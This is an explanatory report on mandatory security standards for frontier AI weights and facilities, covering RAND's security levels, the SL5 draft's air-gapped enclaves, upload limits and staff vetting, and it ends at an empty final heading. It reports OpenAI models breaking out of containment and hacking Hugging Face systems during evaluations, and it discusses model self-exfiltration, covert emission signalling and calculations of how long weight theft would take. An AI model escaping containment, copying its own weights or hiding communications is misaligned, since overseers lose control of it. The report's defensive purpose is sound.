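# Mandatory security standards for frontier AI facilities: adoption and enforcement across jurisdictions

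## What a security standard protects and how to tell whether it binds

A security standard for frontier AI is a set of requirements for protecting the most capable AI models, and the facilities that hold them, from theft, tampering and unauthorised use. Frontier AI facilities are the sites, usually data centres, where companies train, store or run these models. The standard mainly protects the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who copies them can run the model.

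Security standards can be voluntary or mandatory. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) studied seven US regimes that enforce security standards in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. The bodies that set up these regimes believed that market forces alone would not produce adequate safeguards. Supporters of binding rules for frontier AI make much the same argument. Others prefer to start with voluntary standards. *AI Integrity* (2026), a paper on hidden tampering with models, recommends that NIST, the US standards agency, write them for frontier developers.

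### Model weights and where they sit

A language model turns input into output through a very long series of multiplications and additions. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by, and training adjusts them until the outputs are good. A frontier model's weights form a file terabytes in size.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the US research organisation RAND, explained why an attacker would want the weight file more than anything else in the building. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while RAND estimated that running a finished model cost less than half a US cent per thousand tokens, or roughly 750 words. A thief avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. He also needs the model's architecture, the plan for how the weights fit together, but RAND thought he might infer it from the weights themselves.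 *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) compared this with the theft of research ideas, which help only a rival who has the chips, data and engineers to use them, whereas a stolen weight file is a working product.

The file is rarely in one place. RAND listed five environments that need protection:

- the training run itself
- the research environment, where staff modify and study trained models
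- internal deployment, for the company's own use
- public deployment, where customers send queries over the internet
- on-premises deployment, where a separate organisation runs the model on its own machines

Thiergart (2025), in the talk *Security*, said that researchers at AI companies sometimes still kept weights on their own hardware and laptops, though she expected the practice to shrink. Each extra copy gives attackers another target. Encryption protects weights on a disk or in transit, but a computer ordinarily has to decrypt them before it can calculate with them. Confidential computing uses special hardware to protect data during the calculation. The experts RAND consulted agreed overwhelmingly on its value, but in mid-2024 RAND judged it not yet ready for production use.

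Once a copy of a model's weights gets out, it cannot be recalled. The owner still has the original and may not notice the loss, and the new holder can duplicate the file at will. The French company Mistral deliberately released its Mixtral 8x7b model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that, as the US government agency NTIA noted, is designed to escape control by any one party. A thief could do the same with stolen weights, and nobody could then reach all the machines holding copies. Developers also train many of their safeguards into the weights, so whoever holds the file can strip them out and redistribute an unrestricted version, as *AI Security Priorities* (2026) points out.

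RAND counted at least one case, "and arguably two", in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), however, lists no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025. The two sources probably define theft differently, since someone who leaks files they were allowed to hold is not an intruder. Neither finding is very reassuring, because national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

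### Theft, sabotage and misuse from inside

*AI Integrity* treats confidentiality and integrity as separate pillars of a security standard. Theft breaches confidentiality, while sabotage breaches integrity by altering the model or its training data so that the model performs badly or secretly serves someone else's interests. A standard can easily cover only one of these. RAND's 2024 study covered theft, copying and mimicry but not integrity, so a law that copied its measures wholesale would contain little aimed at sabotage. Thiergart thought that sabotage would still matter even if China caught up with US developers, because closely matched rivals have more reason to cripple each other's systems.

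Insider misuse overlaps with both. An employee with legitimate access can carry the weights out, alter them, or use the model in place for forbidden purposes. The last of these moves no files, so it sets off no export alarm. In May 2025, Thiergart argued that companies should also treat AI models as a new type of insider, an idea that sounds less speculative now. In July 2026, the newsletter Transformer reported in *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls* that OpenAI models had broken out of containment during internal evaluations and hacked into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Breaking out differs from self-exfiltration, in which a model copies its own weights to an outside server, but the same security controls have to stop both.

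Distillation, in which a company trains its own model on the outputs of someone else's, is also often called theft. US officials described Chinese firms' use of it as "stealing", according to Transformer. The weights never leave the owner's servers, so locks on the server hall don't prevent distillation, and a law against unauthorised access to weights may not cover it.

A frontier developer (a company that trains models above a legal threshold) often rents its computing power from a cloud company. Even RAND's lowest security level relies on cloud providers to physically protect the data centre, yet RAND addressed its recommendations to the AI organisations. Weight custody (the storage, use and transfer of weights, with the responsibility for keeping them safe) can therefore be split between two companies, with the developer holding the passwords and the cloud company employing the guards.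 A statute that binds only the developer affects those guards only through the developer's contract with the cloud company, if at all.

### RAND's attackers and five security levels

RAND's 2024 study still provides the common vocabulary for discussing these standards. It drew on interviews with 32 experts, including 14 staff of frontier AI companies and six government security specialists, and lists 38 attack vectors (ways of getting at a model's weights) in nine categories. These include unpatched software, stolen passwords, bribery, compromised suppliers, armed break-ins and military takeover.

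The researchers then sorted attackers into five classes by people, time and money, and scored how likely an attacker in each class was to succeed with each vector against an average technology company with basic defences. A score of 1 means a chance of up to 20 percent and a score of 5 a chance above 80 percent. Social engineering (tricking staff) scores 3 even for amateurs. Bribery scores 1 for a lone professional and 4 for a crime syndicate. In RAND's table, nine of the 38 vectors score above 1 only for states, but this number is approximate, since RAND gives it as eight in one passage and "about a dozen" in another. Distillation scores low for every class, though the researchers warn that this could change quickly.

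These scores are rounded averages of opinions, which differed more widely on spies, suppliers and physical intrusion than on hacking. The exact numbers matter less to lawmakers than the fact that each vector gives attackers a separate way to reach the same target, so excellent software security does not make up for an engineer who takes bribes.

From the attacker classes RAND derived five security levels, SL1 to SL5. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

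| Level | Attacks that the system should stop | Rough scale of the attack | One measure added at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Staff log in with a second proof of identity besides a password |
| SL2 | Opportunistic efforts by professionals | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights stay on servers and never on local devices |
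| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with access | Authorised staff reach the weights only through software that makes copying hard |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with state resources | Hardware caps the rate at which data can leave the weight store |
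| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion | Stored weights sit on a network with no connection to the outside world |

The definition of SL5, the highest level, is weaker than the others. It describes a system that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" of its attackers, while a system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely thwart" its attackers. RAND stated in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. A year later, Thiergart informally estimated, based on her own dealings with frontier developers, that most were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with some still much lower.

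Experts agreed closely on what SL1 and SL2 require and disagreed on some details of SL3. They disagreed fundamentally about the two highest levels, SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures were sufficient against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state operation. If a law required "SL4", courts would have to deal with that dispute. Such a law would also go against RAND's advice that the levels "are not meant to be used as a standard" and that its lists of measures were not a compliance regime. Later work, including the draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), has tried to provide a standard.

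### Kinds of standard, kinds of duty

A prescriptive standard names the measures a company must take, such as keeping the weights on servers, encrypting them, and requiring two people to approve each access. An inspector can check compliance against a list. But a company can complete the list and still be insecure, because its own weak point was not on it or because attackers have changed their methods.

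An outcome-based standard specifies a result and lets the company decide how to achieve it. RAND's one-line definitions of its security levels are outcome-based (for example, the system must stop a ten-person syndicate with $1 million), while its lists of measures are closer to prescriptive standards. Outcomes are harder to verify than prescribed measures because a year without a break-in may mean good defences or no serious attempt. A regulator therefore has to rely on staged attacks and expert judgement.

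A risk-based standard requires measures in proportion to the danger. *Regulating AI Agents (2026)* describes the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI this way, with providers setting security goals based on foreseeable threats and then choosing proportionate protections. This approach suits a field that changes every few months. But it also leaves the company to be the first to judge how dangerous it is, and RAND warned that organisations left to define their own requirements can reach "wildly different conceptions" of what is enough. That is much less tolerable when outsiders bear the loss than when the company does. Real regimes mix the kinds of standard, and the strictest model that Mitch and colleagues sketched for AI combines all three.

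The distinction between security duties and disclosure duties matters more for whether a standard binds. A security duty is a legal obligation to protect weights or facilities, while a disclosure duty is a legal obligation to publish or report how one protects them. Article 55(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act creates a security duty because it obliges providers of the most capable models to protect them against unauthorised access, release and theft. A law that only requires a developer to publish its security policy creates a disclosure duty, however detailed the policy is. A company with weak security can satisfy such a law by describing that security accurately. Disclosure is still useful, because customers and journalists can read the policy and a false statement may itself break the law.

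### The six questions

Mitch and colleagues found that regimes with weak requirements, verification or enforcement achieved less compliance and left more gaps in security. Strength in one element did not make up for weakness in another. Likewise, a strong answer to one of the six questions below does not make up for a weak answer to another. Together, the answers show whether a jurisdiction has a binding security standard and how much protection it provides.

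1. Is the rule in force? The common mistake is to count a bill as law. In July 2026, as Transformer reported, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the Frontier Act, which would let the US government suspend the development or deployment of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. Introducing a bill obliges no company to do anything. An enacted statute can mislead in the same way if its start date lies in the future or its duties wait for a regulator's detailed rules.

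2. Whom and what does it cover? A title such as "AI security act" may conceal a law that binds developers and omits data-centre operators, or one that covers theft and omits sabotage. Some gaps are sensible. When a developer publishes a model's weights for anyone to download, guarding particular copies no longer serves a purpose.

3. Does it require protection, or only disclosure? Here people count a published policy as protection. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examined Anthropic's commitment to its "ASL-3 Security Standard", under which the company would judge whether it was "highly protected against most attackers' attempts" to steal weights. The assessors found the commitment vague and wanted a number that the measures had to meet. Anthropic had published more than some rivals, which had made no public security commitments at all. It was still a company's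 promise about itself, and a law that merely required its publication would not turn the promise into a duty to keep anyone out.

4. Against which attacker? Words like "reasonable" and "appropriate" name nobody. Even a named attacker can deceive a quick reader. Anthropic's list included state-sponsored programmes, but only those that use broad, untargeted techniques, and it excluded novel chains of attack. Someone who stopped at "state-sponsored" would credit the company with a defence against spies that it had not claimed.

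5. Who checks? A company may certify itself, hire an auditor or open its doors to government inspectors, and the word "verified" can describe all of these. A power to inspect is also no proof that anyone has inspected. Auditing methods differ a good deal in what they can find.

6. Has a breach had consequences? A large maximum fine looks like enforcement even if no authority has ever imposed it. An unused fine is ambiguous, though. Perhaps every company complied, perhaps nobody looked, or perhaps the power is only weeks old. The lack of confirmed weight thefts does not settle the matter, because a company can break a security duty without suffering a theft, just as a driver can speed without crashing.

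### A worked example

Suppose that Norland, an invented country, has passed a Frontier Model Security Act with five sections:

- Section 1 applies the Act to any company that trains a model with more than 10^26 calculations.
- Section 2 obliges the company to take reasonable measures, in view of foreseeable threats, to prevent the theft of model weights.
- Section 3 obliges it to publish a yearly summary of those measures.
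- Section 4 lets the technology ministry demand documents and fine a company up to 2 percent of its turnover.
- Section 5 brings the Act into effect on 1 January 2026.

It is now the autumn of 2026, and the ministry has demanded no documents and imposed no fines.

The Act is in force, but it covers only developers, so a cloud company that merely hosts another firm's weights has no duties under it. Section 2 requires protection against theft but doesn't cover sabotage. It also leaves unclear which attackers developers must protect against. A foreign intelligence service is arguably a foreseeable threat, but until the ministry or a court decides that it is, a company can argue that SL2 measures are reasonable. The ministry may check compliance on paper but doesn't have to, and no breach has had any consequence so far.

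Norland therefore has a binding security duty on developers, but the duty covers only theft, the required level of protection is undefined, and there is no record of enforcement. It would be an overstatement to say that the Act protects Norland's models from foreign states. Section 2 does make the Act more than a transparency law. Without it, a developer could keep its weights on an unlocked office laptop and still comply, provided that it disclosed this in the yearly summary.

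## What protection against states would require

A law could fill the gap in Norland's Act by explicitly requiring developers to keep out foreign intelligence services. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft from March 2026, is a detailed attempt to work out what that would involve. The SL5 Task Force, a project of the US non-profit Institute for Security and Technology, wrote it with help from AI companies, data-centre operators and security specialists. The acknowledgements name senior security staff of OpenAI and Anthropic and a former cybersecurity director of the US National Security Agency (NSA), but they don't necessarily endorse every part of it.

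The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is not binding. It supplements NIST's large catalogue of security controls and covers only the measures that take years to prepare, so a company could follow all of it and still fall short of SL5. A web edition marked as updated on 4 June 2026 is still numbered version 0.1 and lists 43 controls, but it is hosted on what looks like a private development machine and may not be an official revision.

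### The attacker and the target

The task force assumes RAND's worst case, an SL5 attacker with 1,000 specialists, several years and up to $1 billion. RAND's definition covers only the handful of operations that matter most to the most capable states. By contrast, the top cyber powers can run SL4-class operations more than 100 times a year, according to earlier RAND work cited by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues.

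The task force expects an AI company to become one of those few top targets when it comes close to fully automating its own research. A model that can do AI research speeds up the development of its successors, which gives a rival state strong reasons to steal it or to stop the company from using it. The task force argues that by then the company gains more from using the model internally than from serving it to customers. That claim matters because the SL5 network has no link to the outside world and so cannot serve customers. Thiergart, who co-leads the task force, said in 2025 that whether companies could keep running finished models at SL5 was still an open problem. The draft allows it, but only for internal use.

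Besides weights, the protected assets include research and software that would help a rival build a similar model, the data that goes into the model, and its outputs. The task force wants to keep all of these secret, unaltered and available, so its scope includes sabotage, which RAND's 2024 study did not cover. However, each company decides which of its models are "covered models" that need SL5. A legislature that adopted the draft would have to replace that choice with its own threshold, or a company could escape the rules by designating no models.

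### An isolated network with enclaves inside it

The SL5 network is air-gapped, with no connection to the internet or any other outside network. This removes the usual route of a remote attack, in which someone breaks in from abroad and sends the stolen files back the same way. The network can still span several sites, including offices in cities such as San Francisco, over encrypted lines. Traffic on each line passes through at least two encryption devices in series, made by different manufacturers, so a flaw or back door in one doesn't expose the traffic. The task force is not sure that even this is enough over long distances, and lists the problem among its three main open questions.

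The weight enclaves are inside the network and hold the covered models, along with the machines that need direct access to them to train, run or study them. Each enclave occupies a single site. Only code that has passed testing and been cryptographically signed may run there, and nobody may write and try out code interactively. These rules stop an employee, or an intruder with an employee's password, from running a short script that copies the weights. Two people must also approve each critical operation on the covered models, though each company decides which operations are critical.

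Researchers do most of their work outside the enclaves, in the wider network. AI models that design experiments also run them in confined environments on that network, and reach the enclaves only through controlled interfaces. The task force counts AI models among the possible insiders but leaves measures specific to them for a later version. It reasons that defences against states provide much of the same protection.

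### A limit on outbound data

The enclave's last line of defence is a hardware limit on how fast data can leave it. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* argues for this limit. Model weights are enormous files compared with emails or source code, so a low enough cap might let ordinary text through but prevent theft of the weights, even by an attacker who fully controlled the servers.

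The task force sets no figure for the cap and lists it as an open question, so these numbers are only illustrative. A model with one trillion parameters (individual weights), each stored in one byte, takes up 10^12 bytes, or 8 × 10^12 bits. Transferring it out at 1 megabit (one million bits) per second would take 8 million seconds, or about 93 days. At 10 megabits per second, it would take about 9 days.

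| Outbound limit | Time to copy the whole model | Text that fits through the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 31,000 tokens per second |
| 10 megabits per second | 9 days | 310,000 tokens per second |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 3.1 million tokens per second |
| 1,000 megabits per second | 2.2 hours | 31 million tokens per second |

The last column assumes four bytes of uncompressed text per token. At the lowest limit, about 600 copies of the model could each write 50 tokens a second. That's plenty for a small research team. But a company that wants to automate its research would probably run many more copies, and its managers would press for a higher limit.

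These times apply if the thief can use all the bandwidth, nobody notices, and he can't shrink the file. If he has to limit himself to a tenth of the traffic to avoid notice, 93 days becomes two and a half years. But if he first compresses each parameter to half a byte, at some cost in quality, he needs only 46 days. If two enclaves hold the same model, he can take half from each and finish in half the time. A model with 10 billion parameters can be copied out in 22 hours at 1 megabit per second, so the cap gives small models little protection. The task force acknowledges that the cap works only for models much larger than the outputs that have to leave the enclave.

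*Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* accurately describes the cap as a way to gain time to detect a theft. It proposes compressing text before it leaves the chips, because text shrinks more than weights do. If a company's outputs shrank to a tenth of their size, it could lower its cap from 10 megabits per second to 1, and stealing the weights would take 93 days instead of 9. The task force suggests other ways to reduce output, such as removing a model's intermediate reasoning before sending its answer. Rinberg and four co-authors, one of whom works at Anthropic, report that Anthropic has adopted upload limits to prevent the theft of weights, though an upload limit alone falls far short of an SL5 enclave.

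The same cap also hinders training a model across several sites. In the usual method, each site trains on part of the data, and the sites repeatedly exchange corrections containing one number for every parameter. An uncompressed exchange is therefore about as large as the model and would take 93 days at 1 megabit per second. One exchange a day would require about 93 megabits per second. At that rate, a thief could take the whole model in a day, because the hardware cannot distinguish corrections from stolen weights.

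Under the draft, enclaves may not connect directly to one another over a network, and anything above the cap must travel on encrypted disks. The task force speculates that some training could work with one disk delivery a day, but it concedes that training across distant sites may be infeasible. If so, a company that has spread its chips over several states to find enough electricity could not use them together for one training run.

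### Rooms built to intelligence standards

Network controls don't stop someone who physically enters the building, so all the hardware of the SL5 network, and every desk from which staff access it, must be inside a "Red Zone". This zone must be built to a subset of the rules in Intelligence Community Directive 705, which governs the rooms where US officials handle some of their most sensitive secrets.

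A Red Zone's walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier, which makes it hard to enter unseen. Soundproofing stops eavesdropping, and the general ban on windows stops anyone outside from reading a screen. Entrances have two interlocking doors so that nobody can slip in behind a colleague. Motion sensors cover the interior, and someone must respond to an alarm within 5 or 15 minutes, depending on how staff store the protected material. Nobody may bring in wireless devices, cameras or microphones.

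Electronic equipment also gives off faint radio signals, and a capable state can reconstruct information from them. Red Zones therefore need radio shielding and filtered power lines. The racks that run covered models need their own shielding, which weakens signals by 100 decibels, a ten-billion-fold reduction in power. The task force adds the more speculative risk that an advanced model might deliberately vary these emissions to communicate with the outside.

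Inspection is the weak point for a binding standard. An official body accredits government facilities of this kind, but under the draft the company's own chief security officer or site manager would accredit its facility. The task force lists as an open question whether such self-certification gives meaningful assurance. It also hasn't settled how much shielding the racks need, or whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building.

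### Chips, suppliers and data

AI chips normally take their instructions from a conventional computer, called the host. An attacker who controls the host can often read whatever is in the chip's memory, including decrypted weights. The task force wants chips that decrypt weights only internally and block the host's access to them, whatever software the host runs. Encrypting the data sent between chips protects it from someone who taps the cables. Tamper protection, which may include erasing the data, guards against someone who opens the chip. A secret key built in at the factory lets each chip prove its identity and show that it runs approved software.

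Chips on the market don't yet meet these requirements. According to the task force, memory isolation in Nvidia's Blackwell chips depends on the host's processor, and commercial chip makers leave physical attacks out of their threat models. Approved software can also leak data if an attacker combines several operations that are harmless on their own. The task force points to a 2024 research design, Ascend-CC, that checks the order of operations and doesn't require trusting the host's processor. It isn't certain that this design would work for normal training and research, or that suitable chips will be available in time.

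All of this fails if somebody alters the chip during manufacture. The supply-chain rules therefore require companies to keep an inventory of suppliers, use more than one where they can, screen key people at outside developers and inspect critical parts, for example with X-rays. Companies must also test a sample of AI chips before accepting a delivery. Sampling is good at catching a faulty design that affects every chip, but it could easily miss a few altered ones in a shipment of thousands. The US government runs a programme of trusted chip suppliers, but a private company can use it only when working for the government.

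The task force also treats training data as part of the supply chain, because an attacker can plant material in it that makes the finished model misbehave. Outside data has to stay in a separate area until it passes automatic screening, and people review what the software flags. This screening is probably the weakest control in the draft. The task force admits that the best available detection is insufficient against sophisticated adversaries and asks companies to pay for research into better methods.

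### Vetting without the powers of a state

A state can also recruit someone who already has access, or place its own candidate in the company. The task force sorts jobs into five sensitivity levels, from ordinary corporate access to custody of the weights. All staff fill in a disclosure form modelled on the one for US government clearances, and the company checks it against sources that a private employer may lawfully use. At the top two levels, it also interviews the person and their references. The company repeats the checks every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. Staff in sensitive posts must report foreign contacts and travel. Only people at the top level may enter a Red Zone unescorted, and two authorised people must be there at all times, to limit the damage if the checks missed someone.

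Private vetting may well miss someone who poses a risk, because an employer has no access to intelligence files and can't easily learn that a candidate's former colleague works for a foreign intelligence service. The task force calls such vetting "inherently limited" and says that companies may need classified government contracts, information from the government, or new legislation. Because of privacy law, it also doubts that intensive monitoring of staff is feasible in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, or in Illinois.

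Ordinary government security clearances suit the AI industry poorly. Thiergart thinks they take too long and that strict compartments between teams would reduce productivity too much. By her informal count, a very high share of technical staff are not US citizens, and some of them would be hard to replace. She would rather adapt what government can offer and set new tests for anyone who wants to work on the American side. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, proposes that federal agencies develop a screening process for AI staff, with exemptions from employment law if necessary, and cites the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission as a precedent. On either view, a law that simply ordered companies to screen their staff for foreign spies would require something they have no legal means of doing well.

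### Lead times, cost and the present level

The task force wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. To do that, they need to have the parts that take longest in place before a model is dangerous enough to need SL5. Chip makers have to add security features before they finalise a design for production, and features that no chip has yet take years to develop. Shielding, unbroken walls and secure links between sites should be included in a building's plans.

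The target date follows from forecasts about automated research. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* cites OpenAI's expectation of automated researchers by 2028 and a January 2026 statement by Anthropic's chief executive that AI might be one or two years from autonomously building its next generation. If he is right, 2028 could already be late. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the project's web page from the Institute for Security and Technology, forecasts that, on the default path, SL5 will probably arrive after automated AI research.

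Cost estimates are much less detailed. Nevo writes that full-scale SL5 facilities in the United States would need "tens of billions in funding", but shows no calculation and doesn't separate the security measures from the data centres and chips that any developer has to buy. Legislators therefore can't use the figure to work out how much a security duty would add to a company's costs. Nevo suggests starting with a feasibility study and small pilot sites that run models but don't train them. Both would produce better cost figures, and the pilot sites could also house a model in an emergency if it turns out after training to need strong protection.

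Nobody has published an audit of how close companies are to protection against states. In May 2025, Thiergart informally estimated that most were at SL2 to SL3 and thought that a few of the most advanced might be starting on SL4. She named no company's level, and her estimate may now be out of date. Nevo judges by published plans instead, and notes that version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's safety framework committed to only SL2, even for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. A company may do more than its plan says, so this isn't a measurement either. The sources agree about the top level, SL5. Nevo states that no existing facility or plan can both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against top-priority state operations, and the Institute for Security and Technology says that current best practice does not reach SL5.

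### Can a company hold off a state?

Some people doubt that all these measures together would be enough, because a state needs only one route that the company has left open. It can tap cables, threaten an employee's relatives or, in the extreme, send soldiers, and it can keep trying for years under the protection of its own law. RAND defines even SL5 only as a level at which a system could "plausibly" thwart most such operations.

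Advocates of SL5 concede much of this. Thiergart says that SL5, unlike the levels below it, requires industry and government to work together. Nevo goes further and recommends that the government own the most secure data centres and run them in partnership with companies, much as it does with the Department of Energy's national laboratories. If SL5 can only be reached this way, it makes little sense to require private companies to reach it alone.

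The objection is less convincing against strong security in general. Only a few operations belong to the top class, so measures that would fail against them can still stop the far more numerous attacks one step below. Thiergart also argues that companies can at least make attacks much more expensive. A legislature could therefore require an isolated network, a cap on outbound data and shielded rooms, which a company can build and an inspector can check, but it could not sensibly require companies to stop every state attack. Nevo favours developing the tools now and deciding later whether to require, subsidise or merely offer them, which avoids slowing companies down before the need is clear. The risk is that companies won't use the tools once they are available, since a competitor that doesn't use them moves faster.

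### What a standard for weights leaves exposed

A 10-kilobyte file of code can pass through a 1-megabit-per-second limit in less than a tenth of a second. If that file describes a new way of training models, it may be worth as much to a rival as the weights. RAND examined this problem in its July 2026 report on algorithmic insights, the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power language models needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months.

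A stolen technique, unlike a stolen weight file, can improve every model the thief trains afterwards. The researchers' example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Someone who stole it before publication would not have gained a working model, but could have made their own models much more useful.

The researchers asked 20 experts which attacks were feasible for each of RAND's five classes of attacker, and found 44 ways to obtain insights. Six of them have no counterpart in the 2024 study of weights. These include looking over someone's shoulder, drawing information out of an employee in conversation, and learning it from a former employee. The experts thought the idea behind the transformer, the design used in today's language models, was compact enough that it could have leaked through an overheard phone call. A newer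 danger is that an internal AI coding assistant with access to the whole codebase may show one team another team's secrets.

The experts worried most about human sources. They also rated several kinds of attack, such as using exposed passwords or tricking staff, as feasible even for amateurs, because these depend more on the defender's mistakes than the attacker's skill. Twenty people's judgements can't establish exact probabilities, but they suggest that a company could have excellent secure enclaves for its model weights and still lose its best ideas through conversations at a conference.

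The main defence is compartmentalisation, where each person sees only the part of the work they need. RAND defines five security levels for insights, on top of the five for weights. The lower two are mostly ordinary good practice, and the researchers think most frontier developers might already follow much of it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that the upper two could require isolated facilities, intensive vetting and restrictions on remote work, travel and communication, perhaps with government support. These measures would disrupt research more than guarding a weight file does, since AI researchers make progress largely by talking to each other.

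The SL5 draft counts research and software among its protected assets, but its cap on outbound data protects only large files. A statute that mentions only model weights doesn't cover research insights. Extending it to insights would raise the question of which ideas should be secret, since some are dangerous and others benefit everyone once published. RAND deliberately leaves that question open. It lets companies set different levels for different assets, such as level 4 for weights and level 2 for insights. A legislature could do the same, to avoid putting every conversation between researchers under the rules for a weight enclave.

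## Who supports binding standards, and for what

Experts broadly agree that AI companies should guard their models better. It is harder to say how many want a law requiring this, because researchers have tended to ask them about good practice instead.

### Surveys of experts

*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey from April and May 2023. Of the 92 people invited, 51 (55 percent) responded. About half the respondents worked at "AGI labs", meaning companies that want to build AI as capable as people across a wide range of mental tasks, or that do similar research. Most of the others came from universities, think tanks and non-profits.

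Respondents rated 50 statements about what these companies should do, on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". They could skip 20 of the statements, so fewer people answered some of them.

| AGI labs should... | Agree | Disagree | Number asked or answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| have a plan for responding to security incidents | 97% | 3% | 39 |
| take adequate measures against state-sponsored or industrial espionage | 97% | 3% | 38 |
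| share information about threats and incidents with each other | 92% | 0% | 38 |
| match security to model capabilities, eventually equalling intelligence agencies | 88% | 6% | 51 |
| have at least two people make critical decisions | 84% | 3% | 38 |
| check the backgrounds of directors, executives and key staff | 82% | 5% | 38 |
| contain sufficiently dangerous models, for example by air-gapping | 80% | 6% | 51 |
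| comply with information security standards adapted to AGI | 78% | 6% | 51 |
| track all copies of powerful models' weights | 77% | 3% | 39 |

In 2023, 45 of 51 respondents agreed that security should eventually match or exceed that of intelligence agencies (fourth row), a level close to what RAND later called SL5. But the statement gave no date, so a respondent could agree and still think ordinary corporate security would be enough for another decade. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge this and suspect that their abstract wording raised agreement across the survey.

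The figure for security standards is lower partly because seven people answered "I don't know". They may have done so because the statement named two technical standards they had never used. Of the 44 who gave an opinion, 40 agreed.

None of these statements mentions a legal duty. The survey statement closest to one was that labs should notify an appropriate state body before deploying powerful models. Agreement fell to 73 percent, and the average score was 0.9 on a scale from -2 to 2, compared with 1.4 across all 50 statements. Staff of AGI labs averaged only about 0.5. The groups were too small for this difference to be statistically significant, but it fits the suspicion that people in the industry like good security more than government involvement. The sample also leaned towards people with a record in AGI safety, many of them known to the researchers, so it probably contained few sceptics.

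A more recent exercise, *AI Security Priorities*, asked experts to prioritize among worthwhile projects. Fourteen people from industry, government and civil society scored the importance of each project at a workshop, and seven others judged how hard each would be to carry out. AI security standards ranked seventh for cost-effectiveness, a measure that weighs importance against the effort needed and the work already under way. They were not in the top ten for importance, although protocols for auditing AI companies were.

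That result isn't evidence against a law, since an expert might think standards less urgent than better hardware and still want to make them compulsory once they exist. Fourteen people are also too few to represent the field, and three of the authors work for Irregular, a company that sells security assessments and could gain from the recommendations. They disclosed this, and RAND asked its peer reviewers to look for signs of bias. Neither exercise proves that experts want binding rules, because the experts were answering a different question.

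### Pledges and company frameworks

Companies have so far relied mostly on voluntary commitments, such as those leading developers made to the White House in 2023. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) describes a pledge by several of these developers to invest in cybersecurity and insider-threat controls, for "a high level of protection" of unreleased weights. That wording does not specify which attackers the controls should stop, and a company could claim to have kept the pledge at almost any security level above SL1.

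At the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, companies promised to publish frameworks explaining how they would manage catastrophic risks. Twelve did so. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, another six, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had made the same commitment but published nothing, while Alibaba and DeepSeek had never signed. The basic weakness of voluntary commitments is that a thief can target any capable developer that hasn't made one.

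For the study, researchers at SaferAI scored the twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria derived from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework got 0 percent on a criterion it didn't mention, 50 percent for moderate coverage with important gaps, and 100 percent for exemplary treatment. Commitments worded as "we may consider" scored lower than those worded as "we will". Two researchers did the initial scoring and two more checked it for consistency.

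The study's risk treatment score covers containment (security controls that prevent a model's theft or escape), safeguards against misuse, evidence that a model is safe, and monitoring. Anthropic scored highest with 41 percent, followed by OpenAI with 38 percent, Microsoft with 28 and Google DeepMind with 27. The median was 21 percent, and xAI came last with 5. Because the score doesn't measure security alone, a company with detailed misuse filters and a thin section on theft could outscore one with the opposite strengths.

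Low marks do not prove that a company's servers are badly protected. The researchers read policies but did not inspect anything, and they deliberately chose a benchmark that no developer was expected to meet. The score for a hypothetical framework that combines the best existing text on every criterion is a better sign of what companies could promise. It would get 54 percent for risk treatment, more than twice the median.

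Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a US advocacy group, argues that AI developers' safety promises don't last. In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, ARI claims that all three leading companies have weakened or sidestepped their safety promises over the past two years. It gives no examples, so the claim is hard to check.

SaferAI's study partly supports ARI's claim that the three leading companies weakened their commitments. The researchers found that some revisions made commitments weaker or less specific without a clear justification. For example, a draft of xAI's framework set specific capability thresholds, but the final version of August 2025 dropped them. Grok 4, which xAI had released the month before, exceeded the draft's thresholds on tests of cyber capabilities. However, xAI is probably not one of the three companies ARI has in mind, and the thresholds concerned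 what models can do, not how well the company guards them. Some revisions may also be sensible corrections, but outsiders can't easily tell which, because companies often don't publish a list of changes with reasons. Commitments in the industry have sometimes weakened, but ARI hasn't shown that all three leaders weakened theirs.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic propose

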